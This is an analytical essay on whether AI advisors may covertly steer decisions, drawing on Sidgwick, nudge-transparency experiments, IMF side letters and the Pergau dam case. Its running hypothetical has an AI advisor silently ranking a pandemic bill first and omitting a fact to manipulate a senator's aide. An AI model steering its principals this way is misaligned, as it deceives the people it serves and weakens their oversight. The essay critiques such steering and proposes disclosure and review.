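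His argument begins with acts that are harmless or useful only while they are uncommon. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, and so would universal lying. Society can safely announce that celibacy is permissible because most people will still want to marry, but the same announcement about lying would be unsafe because people's feeling against lying would fade. A utilitarian may therefore have reason to tell a beneficial lie and to keep secret that such lies are permissible.

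Suppose a human staffer, convinced that a pandemic bill could save thousands of lives, moves it to the top of one memo, and nobody finds out. The bill gets a hearing, and senators trust memos as much as before. If he announced that staffers may do this for a good cause, other staffers would start reordering memos for their own causes. So Sidgwick can say that secrecy prevents the main harm. But this defence requires the act to stay rare, which is much harder for an AI advisor that thousands of offices use.

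Sidgwick went further and argued that the doctrine itself should stay fairly secret, although he published it in a book. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism", since the enlightened few hide both their rule and the fact that they are hiding it. Sidgwick did not think people could exempt themselves in a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians, because anyone who concluded that he should lie would have to expect others in his position to do the same.

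Philosophers call a morality of this kind esoteric. In *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, Cholbi (2020) defines a theory as esoteric if, supposing it is true, the theory itself gives some people sufficient reason against believing it and relying on it in their decisions. De Lazari-Radek and Singer, Sidgwick's best-known modern defenders, argue in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010) that if the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, secrecy can sometimes make an act right by changing those consequences.

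Charity is a mild example. A consequentialist may believe that well-off people ought to give away a very large share of their income, but also that demanding this in public would put people off giving at all. Recommending a modest share would then do more good. The same reasoning lets consequentialists answer the stock case of a surgeon who secretly kills one patient so that his organs can save several others. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can say that we should keep our horror at such acts, because the world would be far more dangerous without it, while denying that the horror proves the act wrong. Critics may fairly reply that this argument would explain away almost any intuition against the theory.

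### The "Government House" objection

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under such a system, an elite rules by a theory it withholds from the people it rules, and trains them in simpler beliefs that it finds useful. Williams objected both to the elitism and to the idea that openness between rulers and ruled matters only for its effects. Someone who agrees with him can object to the staffer's secret reordering even if it works perfectly, because the staffer has decided for the senator what she is fit to know.

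De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply, in essence, that the label gets its force from its association with colonialism. Colonial governors mostly did not know better than the people they ruled, and they often served themselves. A consequentialist can condemn them for that, and can count resentment, abuse and error among the harms of any elite that keeps secrets. But none of this shows that secrecy could never do more good than harm.

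That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the colonial comparison refutes Sidgwick by itself, but it leaves a practical problem. The governors also thought they knew better, and by hiding their reasoning from the governed, they cut themselves off from the people best placed to correct it. The staffer does the same when he secretly reorders the memo. He may be right about pandemics and still underestimate how much the recommendation would hurt the senator.

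Cholbi turns this into an objection in principle. He argues that people have a special, first-personal knowledge of what benefits and burdens them, so a theory can't justify how it distributes benefits and burdens unless they can scrutinise it. The senator knows what she promised her voters and how much her seat matters to her. A committed consequentialist can reply that these facts only make secret steering riskier, and that a well-informed staffer could allow for them. The two sides disagree about whether a justification has to be given to another person, and better evidence about consequences won't settle that.

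### Public rules for secret acts

A position between Kant's and Sidgwick's allows secrets that people have agreed to in general terms. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) as second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. A government may keep a policy or process secret if it has publicly justified the decision to do so. Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, similarly allow secret operations if their use "is justified at some point in a deliberative process". Luban's point about levels of generality supports a similar view. The police can't publish the date of a raid, but they can publish and defend a policy of making surprise raids. Sidgwick's liar can't publish and defend his permission to lie, because it stops working when people know about it.

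Sealed bidding is a familiar example. Companies competing for a public contract submit their prices without seeing one another's, which prevents the last bidder from undercutting the rest by a dollar. Every bidder knows the rule and what it hides before bidding. The buyer opens the bids at a set time and can usually disclose them after awarding the contract.

In blind peer review, a journal hides the author's name from the reviewers because it might bias them, and often hides the reviewers' names from the author because revealing them might discourage honest criticism. The editor knows everyone's identity and can step in if a reviewer has a conflict of interest. Unlike a sealed bid, a reviewer's name may stay secret permanently, so the author depends on the editor to catch abuse.

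Unannounced inspections keep only the date secret. Under US federal law, inspectors must visit nursing homes without warning, and anyone who tips off a home faces a fine. Standard inspections can be no more than 15 months apart. The homes know who will come, what the inspectors will look for and roughly how long the wait will be. The policy works partly because the homes know about it, since a home that expects a surprise visit has reason to behave well every day.

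All of these rules hide a fact, but none of them allows someone to push the decision-maker toward an outcome without her knowledge. Hiding an author's name helps a reviewer judge the paper by the journal's standards, whereas the silent ranking makes it harder for the aide to judge the bills by the senator's standards.

Airport security comes closer to permitting real deception. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags to check whether screeners are paying attention. Screeners know that this happens but can't tell in advance which images are fake, and the software reveals each test after they respond. A board could adopt a similar rule for its AI advisor, letting it occasionally put a bad recommendation into a draft and reveal it before any vote. This still would not be steering, because nobody would want the board to adopt the bad recommendation.

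### Authorisation, limits and review

A public rule needs someone with the standing to adopt it. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that citizens authorise a government to make decisions within certain limits and don't have to approve the content of each one. They can therefore authorise some decisions without knowing their content. She restricts the argument to shallow secrets, which people know exist, and excludes deep secrets, whose existence is hidden. A restriction that nobody has heard of can't guide anyone's conduct, so it can't have authority over them.

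Mokrosinska's argument starts from a government's right to rule, and an AI vendor has no such right over a senator. Only the institution that an AI advises could permit it to hide anything. A committee would have to give that permission as a whole, under its own procedures, because a chairperson who consents alone may be the one who benefits. If the committee acts for the public, it should also publish the rule that permits the secrecy.

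The rule also needs limits that its users can't stretch. Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that allowing secrecy "when necessary" is too weak a limit. Britain's freedom of information law let ministers veto disclosure in exceptional cases, and they used the veto to withhold Cabinet minutes about military action in Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that important minutes might always turn out to be the exceptional case. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about emergency powers, arguing that however carefully a law lists the emergencies that justify suspending it, a government can claim that a new emergency justifies setting the list aside.

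Mokrosinska still allows that people may later be glad someone broke the rules. She uses the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justifying an act, with reasons available in advance, and vindicating it, when the agent has no reason to regret it despite the moral harm it involved. If the silent ranking led to a law that stopped a pandemic, even the senator might be glad of it. But an act can be vindicated only afterwards, so a developer can't rely on vindication to permit such acts in an advisor's instructions.

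Later review keeps permission for secrecy from becoming unlimited. Some central banks use delayed disclosure for emergency loans, which lets the public discover wrongdoing, but often too late to reverse it. Oversight committees can act sooner, though Mokrosinska acknowledges in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that they also work in secret and depend on the secret-keepers for information. Her remedies include giving opposition parties seats, passing information to a second group when the first sees cause for concern, and giving committees the power to subpoena. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, Bruno (2017) thinks unchecked secrecy is "all but certain to be abused" and suggests that judges examine the government's claims confidentially. For an AI advisor, the equivalent would be a complete record of what it hid, held by someone other than the vendor and examined while the institution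 can still change its decision.

Suppose a vendor adds "This system may steer you" to every answer. This turns a deep secret into a shallow one, but the aide still doesn't know whether a particular memo is steering her, in which direction or for whom. She can either discount all the advice, including the good, or carry on as if the notice weren't there. The vendor also wrote the notice alone, and an aide who clicks "accept" has not given the committee's consent.

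If a more specific notice said that the advisor gives extra weight to preventing catastrophes when it ranks health bills, the aide could correct for that weighting. But the vendor would then have disclosed most of the steering, and it could just as easily mark the pandemic bill. Its only remaining reason not to would be the hope that the aide won't make the correction.

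## Nudging: what transparency means and what it costs

Whether people correct for an influence once they know about it is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it most closely with nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters people's choices, without removing any option or changing incentives much. The standard example, from *Nudge* (2008) by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a school cafeteria that puts healthy food early in the line and at eye level, where students are more likely to take it. Less healthy food is still available at the same price.

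The silent ranking of the health bills fits this definition, because every bill stays on the list and the aide can recommend any of them. Leaving out the support for the insulin bill doesn't fit, because the aide loses a fact she needed. A defence of nudging therefore covers only some of the ways an AI advisor might steer decisions.

Thaler and Sunstein argue that people often choose badly by their own standards, for example by saving less for retirement than they mean to. A nudge can help them cheaply, and anyone who disagrees can still choose otherwise. They add that it makes no sense to object to such influence in general, because a school cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and the placement will affect what students eat.

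Their safeguard is the looser version of the publicity test, which requires only that a government be willing to defend the nudge openly. Yet they reject subliminal messages even if the government announces them, arguing that nobody can monitor an invisible influence. An announced subliminal campaign seems to pass the test, so they need another requirement to rule it out.

### Type and token transparency

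*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) distinguishes type interference transparency, which means that people know what kind of influence is in use, from token interference transparency, which means that they can recognise each instance of it. Bovens imagines a government that fights obesity by splicing pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. If the government has announced that it uses such pictures, it has achieved type interference transparency, as has a cafeteria that announces a policy of rearranging food. Only the cafeteria has token interference transparency, because a student can see where the carrots are on the counter, but a viewer can't see the spliced picture without special equipment.

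Bovens thinks the cafeteria needs no sign as long as a watchful person could work out the intention behind the layout and complain if the government had gone too far. Voters may authorise a policy of nudging, but the outvoted minority should still be able to protect themselves. Citizens also need a way to catch a government that moves from promoting carrots to promoting its own re-election.

Bovens does not require the sign because he believes these techniques "work best in the dark". People who buy a new car often add an expensive radio they would never buy separately the next day. When someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens expects students and savers to react similarly if someone explains the nudge, so more actual disclosure would make the nudge less effective.

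A vendor's notice that "This system may steer you" provides only type transparency. A label on the pandemic bill would provide token transparency. Without the label, even a watchful aide would struggle, for a reason that De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, help to explain. They separate three facts about any nudge:

- the environmental fact, here that the pandemic bill is at the top;
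- the effect fact, that readers favour whatever is at the top;
- the nudger fact, that someone put it there in order to use that effect.

The aide can see the environmental fact and may know the effect fact. But she can't infer the nudger fact from the list, because the bill would also be at the top if it really fitted the senator's criteria best.

Bovens also worries less about nudges toward what people want on reflection, such as a better diet, than about nudges that benefit society at the chooser's expense. The silent ranking belongs in the second group, since the pandemic bill does badly on both of the senator's criteria.

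### Four kinds of nudge

In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue that both sides treat nudges as more alike than they are. They classify nudges by whether the people affected can recognise the aim and the method, and by whether the nudge changes automatic behaviour or a choice people think about. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Automatic behaviour | Reflective choice |
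|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | An airline plays calm music while passengers board | A picture of a fly in a urinal gives men something to aim at |
| **Not transparent** | A canteen switches to smaller plates so that diners eat less | A surgeon who favours an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, not that 10% die |

Only the surgeon's framing is manipulation of choice in the full sense, because it shapes a deliberate decision in a way the patient is unlikely to notice. The silent ranking is the same kind of manipulation, because the order of the bills affects the aide's deliberation without her seeing why.

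According to Hansen and Jespersen, the classification also suggests that disclosure weakens a nudge, as Bovens predicts, mainly when people are making a conscious choice and don't share the nudger's aim. A man who resents being managed can notice the fly and deliberately miss it, but someone who wants to eat less has no such reason to go back to a larger plate.

### Does a nudge have to be transparent to be easy to resist?

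One common argument for transparency is that a nudge is permissible only if people can easily resist it, which requires that they can easily become aware of it, which in turn requires that it be transparent. De Marco and Douglas reject the claim that people can easily resist a nudge only if they can easily become aware of it. In their example, a chief executive secretly has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier and takes that. Liliana feels tempted, reminds herself of her diet and walks on. Both easily resist the nudge without suspecting that there is one.

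A critic could say that Jacob and Liliana resisted some snacks but not the nudge, because resisting a nudge means intending to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this definition makes resistance morally unimportant. By that definition, a person who easily ignored a weak nudge and took exactly what she wanted would still have been unable to resist it.

That answer is persuasive, but its conclusion is narrow because De Marco and Douglas leave open other reasons for transparency, such as holding nudgers to account. Jacob was also safe because he already knew what he wanted and could see all the food. An aide who already knew which bills fitted the senator's criteria would hardly need to ask an AI advisor, and if the summary leaves out support for the insulin bill, willpower won't help her discover it. Resisting a nudge therefore depends much more on knowing what the nudger is doing when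 the nudge comes through advice.

### Experiments that disclosed the nudge

Most experiments on disclosure use defaults, options that take effect unless people change them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues tested defaults in *Warning* (2015) using hypothetical advance directives, forms in which people say what treatment they want if they become too ill to speak for themselves. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers, about 50 years old on average. The article reports 758 participants in one sentence and 1,027 in the next.

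Each participant got a form with answers already ticked, choosing either life-prolonging treatment or comfort. Half learned about the defaults before completing the form and half afterwards. The researchers also told them that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to read the ticks as expert advice. Everyone then completed a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes.

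| Form | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not yet told about defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, told beforehand | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the effect persisted despite disclosure, but it was more than two-fifths smaller when people knew about the default in advance. Among the individual treatments, it was then statistically significant only for dialysis. Defaults had no effect on a broader question about the overall goal of care, where more than 75% of every group chose comfort, seemingly because people with firm views did not need a warning to resist the default.

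*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which students received €10 and could donate any whole number of euros to a fund that buys and retires European carbon permits. Four of the five groups saw a button suggesting €8 as the default. Three of those groups also read that the default might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage higher donations, or both. An early version with 214 students in Rotterdam was inconclusive about the message that mentioned only influence. In the published version, with 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg, the default raised donations and none of the messages significantly changed its effect. The nudge was fairly weak to begin with. In the early sample, the average gift was €2.63 and only about 12% of students gave exactly €8.

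*Ethically deployed defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) reports seven experiments on choices that included drinks, apartment fittings and sharing personal data. The main comparisons involved roughly 100 to 220 people each. In the drinks experiment, which the team described in The Conversation, half the participants read that the default made them more likely to get a healthy drink or an indulgent one. They chose in the same proportions as those who hadn't read this. However, participants judged a disclosed default fairer and were more willing to deal again with someone who had disclosed it.

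Steffel and colleagues think disclosure failed to weaken the defaults because people didn't know how to correct for them. A default makes people think mostly about reasons to accept it, and disclosing it doesn't give them reasons to reject it. Asking people to state their preference between the options did reduce the default's effect. A ministry could have officials write down their own ranking of the options before they read the advisor's.

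The newest meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), combines 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. It found that disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than covert ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). But two corrections for publication bias moved the estimate to just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. The advantage also disappeared in the subset of experiments that included a group with no nudge. The safest reading is that disclosure made little difference on average.

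### What the experiments leave open

In the review *Transparency and nudging* (*Behavioural Public Policy*, 2024), Michaelsen agrees that disclosure rarely weakened a nudge but doubts that the experiments test Bovens's claim properly. Many participants who received a disclosure didn't take it in. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about it. In others, people noticed the nudge without help, and in one student sample 71% spotted an undisclosed default. Comparing disclosed with undisclosed nudges therefore doesn't reliably compare people who know about the nudge with people who don't.

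The messages themselves may also have persuaded people to accept the default. In most of the experiments with real choices, the researcher set the default and often benefited from it, because the default was to answer extra questions for little or no pay. One message told participants that by going along they would "guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants in these experiments worked on online panels where researchers approve their pay, so a disclosure can sound like an instruction from a boss.

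Michaelsen also objects that disclosures vary widely in content, so two experiments on "transparency" may test different things. Surveys in which people say they prefer open nudges often compare a hidden default with an information campaign, and the two differ in much more than openness. The experiments are also too alike in other ways. Defaults account for 88% of the results that Bruns, Fillon and colleagues collected, the stakes were usually tiny, and only two results came from the field.

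Zhuo and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment that most resembles an advisor ranking options. They listed products in order of carbon footprint for 1,219 people in Britain. Telling participants about the order did not significantly change their choices, though this was one of the studies in which many people misunderstood the disclosure.

Disclosure did weaken the nudge in some experiments. Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög found that it cut the share of people donating part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. In another experiment, it weakened a nudge toward a riskier lottery. In one experiment by Steffel and colleagues, it reduced choices of luxury apartment fittings but not of environmentally friendly ones. Each weakened nudge arguably pushed people toward something they had reason to resist once they thought about it. Researchers found no such drop in other charity experiments, so the pattern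 is only suggestive, but it fits what Hansen and Jespersen predicted.

The experiments suggest that the silent ranking might still influence aides after they hear about it, especially if they learn of it from a general notice that they skim. But the pandemic bill conflicts with what the senator asked for, and her aide has a job at stake, so a specific disclosure would probably matter more to the aide than a similar message did to a student choosing a drink.

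The evidence weakens a developer's case for keeping steering secret. If the steering would still work once disclosed, secrecy gains the developer very little, and if it would stop working, the most likely explanation is that the people being steered object to where it leads. Institutions should take little comfort from this, though, because disclosure doesn't protect them from steering that still works after they know about it.

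### "The options must come in some order"

Developers can use Thaler and Sunstein's point about the order in which food is displayed, since some bill has to come first in a list too. John (2023), in *The ethics of self-aware behavioural public policies*, states the argument more generally: earlier government decisions already constrain people's choices, so there is no original state of freedom for a nudge to disturb.

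That may be true of the environmental and effect facts, but it doesn't make the nudger fact unavoidable. Hansen and Jespersen similarly reply that policymakers take on responsibility when they intervene intentionally, even if people would have been influenced in some way anyway.

The hard case is a developer who knows that listing a bill first helps it and still has to choose an order. Alphabetical order favours the bill on asthma over the one on vaccines, and the developer can foresee this. To judge whether the developer also intended it, it helps to ask what they would have done if the top position hurt a bill. A developer who wanted the pandemic bill to win would move it, whereas one who sorts alphabetically would keep the same order.

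The test needs one refinement, because sorting the bills by the senator's two criteria is also a choice made for its effect, which is to help her find the bills she asked for. The test should depend on whether the person who asked for the list set the aim. If no criterion is available, the advisor can order the list at random. Some American states do something similar by rotating candidates' names on ballots, so that being listed first doesn't always help the same candidate.

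Developers can make the same argument about training, since any model will lean one way or another on some questions. That is a good reason not to demand an advisor without any influence, but it doesn't justify hiding a known lean. If anything, it strengthens the case for disclosure, because the institution can't protect itself by looking for a neutral advisor.

Nobody could explain every choice of word and order in a memo, but most of those choices aren't meant to promote an outcome. When the advisor ranks a list, it can state the ranking rule once.

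### Where the cafeteria comparison fails

A cafeteria counter stays in place and is the same for everyone, so a parent, a journalist or a suspicious student can inspect it and warn the others. Bovens can require only that a nudge be transparent to a watchful person because most diners, who never think about the layout, benefit from the few who do.

An AI advisor writes a new memo for each aide, usually in private. The aide can't see what it told other offices or what it would have told her if she had worked for the other party, and nothing on the page shows her that a fact was left out. Since nobody else is reading the same memo, she has to catch any steering herself. The advisor can also fit its approach to each reader, stressing cost to one aide and public opinion to another, while a cafeteria has to pick one layout for everybody.

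According to Schmidt, critics of nudging already worry that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes and mandates, and so harder for individuals and voters to control. Bovens has a fair answer for the cafeteria case, but it doesn't apply to private advice.

A doctor alone with a patient is a closer comparison. John describes a doctor who lists three treatments and says the choice is entirely the patient's, but frames the treatments so that one is plainly the favourite. He suggests people may notice manipulation less when someone offers them an open choice than when someone nudges them. An advisor that ends its memo by telling the aide the decision is hers could lower her guard in the same way.

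The aide therefore needs more than the chance to detect steering in principle. If the advisor prints each bill's score on the senator's two criteria beside its place on the list, the aide can see at once that the pandemic bill is out of order, even if she isn't suspicious and knows nothing about how lists affect their readers.

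## Aid conditionality: open pressure and hidden terms

If the advisor prints each bill's score, the aide can see that it is pushing the pandemic bill, and she can ignore the push without penalty. A government that needs an emergency loan may know just as clearly what its lender wants and still be unable to refuse. Conditionality, which makes aid or loans depend on the recipient adopting stated policies, is usually open steering, though donors and lenders have sometimes kept some of the terms secret.

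### How a conditional loan works

The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, lends to governments that are struggling to pay for imports or foreign debts. The government negotiates a programme with IMF staff and describes it in a letter of intent, which is formally the government's own document. The conditions come in four main forms:

- prior actions, which the government takes before the IMF approves the loan or completes a review;
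- quantitative performance criteria, which are numerical limits on things the government controls, such as its borrowing;
- indicative targets, which are looser numerical goals;
- structural benchmarks, which are reforms that are hard to measure, such as a plan to restructure the banks.

The IMF pays out most loans in instalments (tranches). Its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, reviews the programme before releasing more money. If the government has missed a performance criterion, the board can grant a waiver, for example because the miss was small or temporary. A missed benchmark needs no waiver, but it counts in the overall assessment.

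On 28 May 2026, the IMF's board completed two reviews of Sri Lanka's four-year programme at once and released about $695 million. According to Hiru News, the government had completed the required prior actions by setting electricity and fuel prices high enough to cover costs. It had also met every performance criterion for the end of 2025 and most of the 22 structural benchmarks, some of them late. A Sri Lankan who resents her electricity bill can find out that the IMF wanted the increase, and can blame both the IMF and her government.

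### Offers and threats

In a 1969 essay on coercion, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that an offer makes someone better off than in the normal course of events if she accepts, while a threat makes her worse off if she refuses. By this test, a loan to a country with no claim on the money is an offer, while cutting aid that a country already receives looks more like a threat. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, mention that Yemen lost US aid when it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

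The difficulty is deciding what counts as the normal course of events. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. People who think rich countries owe help to a country in crisis will see conditions on that help as much like a threat. Publishing the terms can't settle whether they are right, because that depends on what the lender owes.

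Even a genuine offer can exploit someone's desperation. A government with a few weeks of foreign currency left may accept policies that its parliament would normally reject. Lenders can fairly say that they need to be repaid, and that the IMF can't help the next country if this one defaults. But that only justifies conditions connected with repayment or the crisis. Under its 2002 guidelines, which still apply, the IMF normally limits its conditions to areas such as budgets, exchange rates and banking, and may have to explain in more detail why any other condition is critical.

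Donor and recipient governments tried to reduce the pressure in the Paris Declaration of 2005. Its first principle was "ownership", meaning recipients should lead their own development policies. Donors agreed to draw their conditions from the recipient's national strategy whenever possible, and to add others only with a sound justification and in the open. The IMF also insists that its programmes should be country-led. Christian Aid, a British charity, asks whether this has been "window dressing" and doubts that letters of intent originate with the governments that sign them. If the charity is right, a government can publish its letter in full and still mislead voters about who chose the policies. A committee that adopts an AI advisor's draft as its own statement can mislead people in the same way.

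When a lender discloses its terms, the borrower can bargain over them or look for another lender, and voters can object to the people responsible. But the terms may still be unfair, and there may be no other lender. Suppose an AI vendor told a ministry that it would withdraw its advisor unless the ministry supported weaker rules for AI companies. The ministry would know that the vendor was steering it, and why, but it might still give in if it could no longer work without the advisor. So besides disclosure, institutions need limits on what a vendor may demand and a way to replace its product.

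### Do open conditions work?

Loan conditions can look more powerful in the agreement than they are in practice. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, started with 272 World Bank loans, completed between 1980 and 1995, that supported reforms such as freeing trade or controlling inflation. The Bank's evaluation department had rated each programme a success or a failure. The table compares the 182 programmes with nearly complete data.

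| | 117 successes | 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Loan size | $160 million | $153 million |
| Weeks of staff time preparing the loan | 141 | 128 |
| Weeks of staff time supervising it | 69 | 101 |

Dollar and Svensson first tried to predict success from domestic politics alone, using 220 programmes. Their model included whether voters had elected the government, how long it had held power, how many crises it faced and how ethnically divided the country was. It predicted 75% of outcomes correctly, a moderate improvement on the roughly 64% that someone would get right by guessing "success" every time.

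The staff figures are harder to interpret because the Bank sends more staff to programmes already in trouble, so supervision probably didn't cause failure. Dollar and Svensson therefore estimated each loan's staff time from characteristics such as the country's region, income and population, which seemed to have no effect on success once politics was accounted for. This estimated staff time had no significant relationship with success. They concluded that a donor's job is "to identify reformers not to create them".

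The main criticism is that every programme in the sample came with a loan, so the comparison can't show whether the same governments would have reformed without one, as Dollar and Svensson acknowledge. A conditional loan might help a willing government commit itself to reform, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs argued that aid had maintained political support for successful reforms. The finding about staff is also weaker than it sounds, because the margins of error roughly tripled in the second step and the study could have missed a sizeable effect.

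Weak enforcement is another reason conditions may have achieved so little. Lenders paid out almost all adjustment loans in full even when governments broke the terms, partly because aid agencies reward their staff for spending the budget. Zambia received four such loans in the 1980s, worth $212 million. The Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money, although its evaluators rated three of the four programmes as failures. A government can promise reforms, take the money and do something else because it knows what its lender wants. An official can't resist an advisor so deliberately if she doesn't know that it is steering her.

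### The Pergau dam

British aid for a hydroelectric dam on Malaysia's Pergau river shows how two governments can know the terms of a deal while the taxpayers funding it don't. In March 1988, Britain's defence secretary, George Younger, signed a protocol linking Malaysian purchases of British arms to aid worth a fifth of their value. Ministers later said they had dropped the link within months, but critics still saw the dam as part of the arms deal. The public learned of the protocol only years later.

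The High Court's judgment in *R v Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1994) describes how the aid went ahead. In March 1989, British officials spent three days in Malaysia assessing the proposed dam. On the third day, Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, offered her Malaysian counterpart up to £68.25 million, on condition that a full economic appraisal followed. About two weeks later, the British companies that wanted to build the dam raised their price from £316 million to £397 million. An economist at the aid agency then judged the project uneconomic, but Britain confirmed its offer in writing three days later. By October 1990, the agency had calculated that the dam would cost Malaysian electricity users £100 million more than cheaper alternatives.

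Tim Lankester, the agency's top official, advised against the project in early February 1991 and asked for a specific ministerial direction if the government was going to fund it anyway. Later that month the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, approved the aid against this advice, arguing that withdrawal would damage Britain's credibility. He gave Lankester the direction in July. The monitoring group Statewatch recounts that a National Audit Office report published in October 1993 revealed Lankester's objections. The World Development Movement, a campaign group, then took the government to court.

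The court ruled in November 1994 that the aid was unlawful. A 1980 law allowed the foreign secretary to give aid "for the purpose of promoting the development" of another country. The judges accepted that he could also consider diplomacy and trade if a project had that purpose, but they found this project so uneconomic that it had no development purpose. According to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, the government then reviewed its other aid projects for the same fault.

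In *R v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs*, the legal scholar Abimbola Olowofoyeku objects that the law didn't require development to be economically sound. Malaysia needed electricity, and a power station would supply it. He says value for money is arguably a matter for Parliament and voters. He also notes that the case didn't deal with the tying of aid to trade. The judges' reasoning would therefore still have applied if ministers had announced the arms link from the start.

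The deal was hidden mainly from British taxpayers and their Parliament. The Malaysian government badly wanted the dam and didn't need to be deceived. An AI vendor and a minister could similarly agree on what an advisor should promote, and although the minister would know, the arrangement would still be hidden from the cabinet or parliament that acted on the advice. Lankester's request at least left a record for the auditors. A ministry could create a similar record by requiring a signed instruction whenever someone tells its AI advisor to favour an outcome despite an official's objection.

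### The IMF's side letters

The IMF permits some secret terms under a public rule. A side letter contains confidential policy commitments that add to a government's letter of intent. Under the IMF's *Use of Fund Resources* decision of 1999, governments may use a side letter only if publishing the commitments would directly undermine the programme or make it more costly. Examples include bank closures, rules for intervening in currency markets and measures that affect key prices.

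The board considers each side letter in a restricted session. Each director's group of countries sends one person, who reads a numbered copy and hands it back. The managing director may first delete details, such as a bank's name or a date, that the board doesn't need for its decision and whose release would do serious harm. In the IMF's *Summing Up by the Acting Chair* (2002), directors reported that governments were using fewer side letters. They also discouraged unwritten understandings, which are harder to monitor.

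Most other programme documents are public. Under the IMF's transparency rules, as amended by its board in November 2024 and set out in the *2025 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy*, a government's consent to publication is "voluntary but presumed". The managing director generally won't recommend a loan unless the government agrees to publish the staff report. Governments can't remove performance criteria or structural benchmarks from a published document unless the information would have qualified for a side letter, and they can't delete information solely because it is politically embarrassing. The IMF also announces waivers. In 2020, 98% of borrowers published their programme reports and 97% published further documents such as the letter of intent, according to IMF figures reported by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

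Anyone can read the IMF's rule permitting confidential side letters, which is second-order publicity in practice. But the IMF keeps even the existence of a particular letter confidential, so the rule provides type transparency without token transparency. The case for secrecy is strong when a government plans to close a failing bank, because announcing the plan would cause a bank run, and the closure soon reveals the plan anyway.

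The 1999 decision also allows secrecy when early release would undermine a government's efforts to "prepare the domestic groundwork for a measure". This is harder to defend, because if a government has secretly promised to raise fuel prices, the people who might obstruct it include drivers and legislators with legitimate objections. A parliament that votes on the increase without knowing about the promise is being steered without disclosure, even though the finance minister knows about it. The IMF's board reads the side letter, but the board represents the lender's members, and the decision doesn't require anyone to show the letter to the borrower's parliament or publish it later.

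Under the decision, a side letter may not contradict or detract from the published letter of intent, and a similar rule would suit AI advisors well. A ministry could let its advisor leave market-sensitive details out of a widely circulated memo, as long as the omission didn't make the rest of the memo misleading and the officials responsible for the choice saw the full version.

### Aid for members of the Security Council

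Sometimes nobody declares the influence, and researchers have to infer it from the results. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries that serve two-year terms and can't immediately stand again. Using data from 1946 to 2001, Kuziemko and Werker compared the US aid each developing country received while it held a seat with the aid it received in other years, allowing for global and regional trends.

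US aid was 59% higher while a country was on the UN Security Council, and UN aid was 8% higher. These averages are not strong evidence by themselves, since the US increase was significant only at the 10% level and the UN increase wasn't significant. The differences between years are more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the council. Members received essentially no extra US aid in the years with the fewest articles, but nearly 170% more in the years with the most. Countries usually start campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis.

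The timing also fits. The table converts their estimates for US aid into percentages above or below a country's usual level.

| Year | US aid |
|---|---|
| Year before election to the council | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the council | +55% |
| Second year on the council | +104% |
| First year after leaving | +22% |
| Second year after leaving | +16% |

Only the figures for the election year and the second year on the council are statistically significant, and the election-year figure is significant at the 10% level. Still, aid did not stay high after a country left the council, as would be expected if membership had simply drawn attention to its needs. Nor did aid start rising before the election, as would be expected if the country had been gaining influence for other reasons. The increase in UN aid seemed to come mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which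 the United States had long had great control.

The study doesn't identify any government that sold its vote or test whether the aid changed how anyone voted. *Buying Votes and International Organizations*, a later working paper, adds voting records from 1960 to 2015. It argues that the United States rewards countries directly when American voters approve of them, and through international organisations such as the IMF when voters are more sceptical. A loan could then have a public letter of intent, public criteria and a public review, while a powerful member's reason for supporting it stayed hidden.

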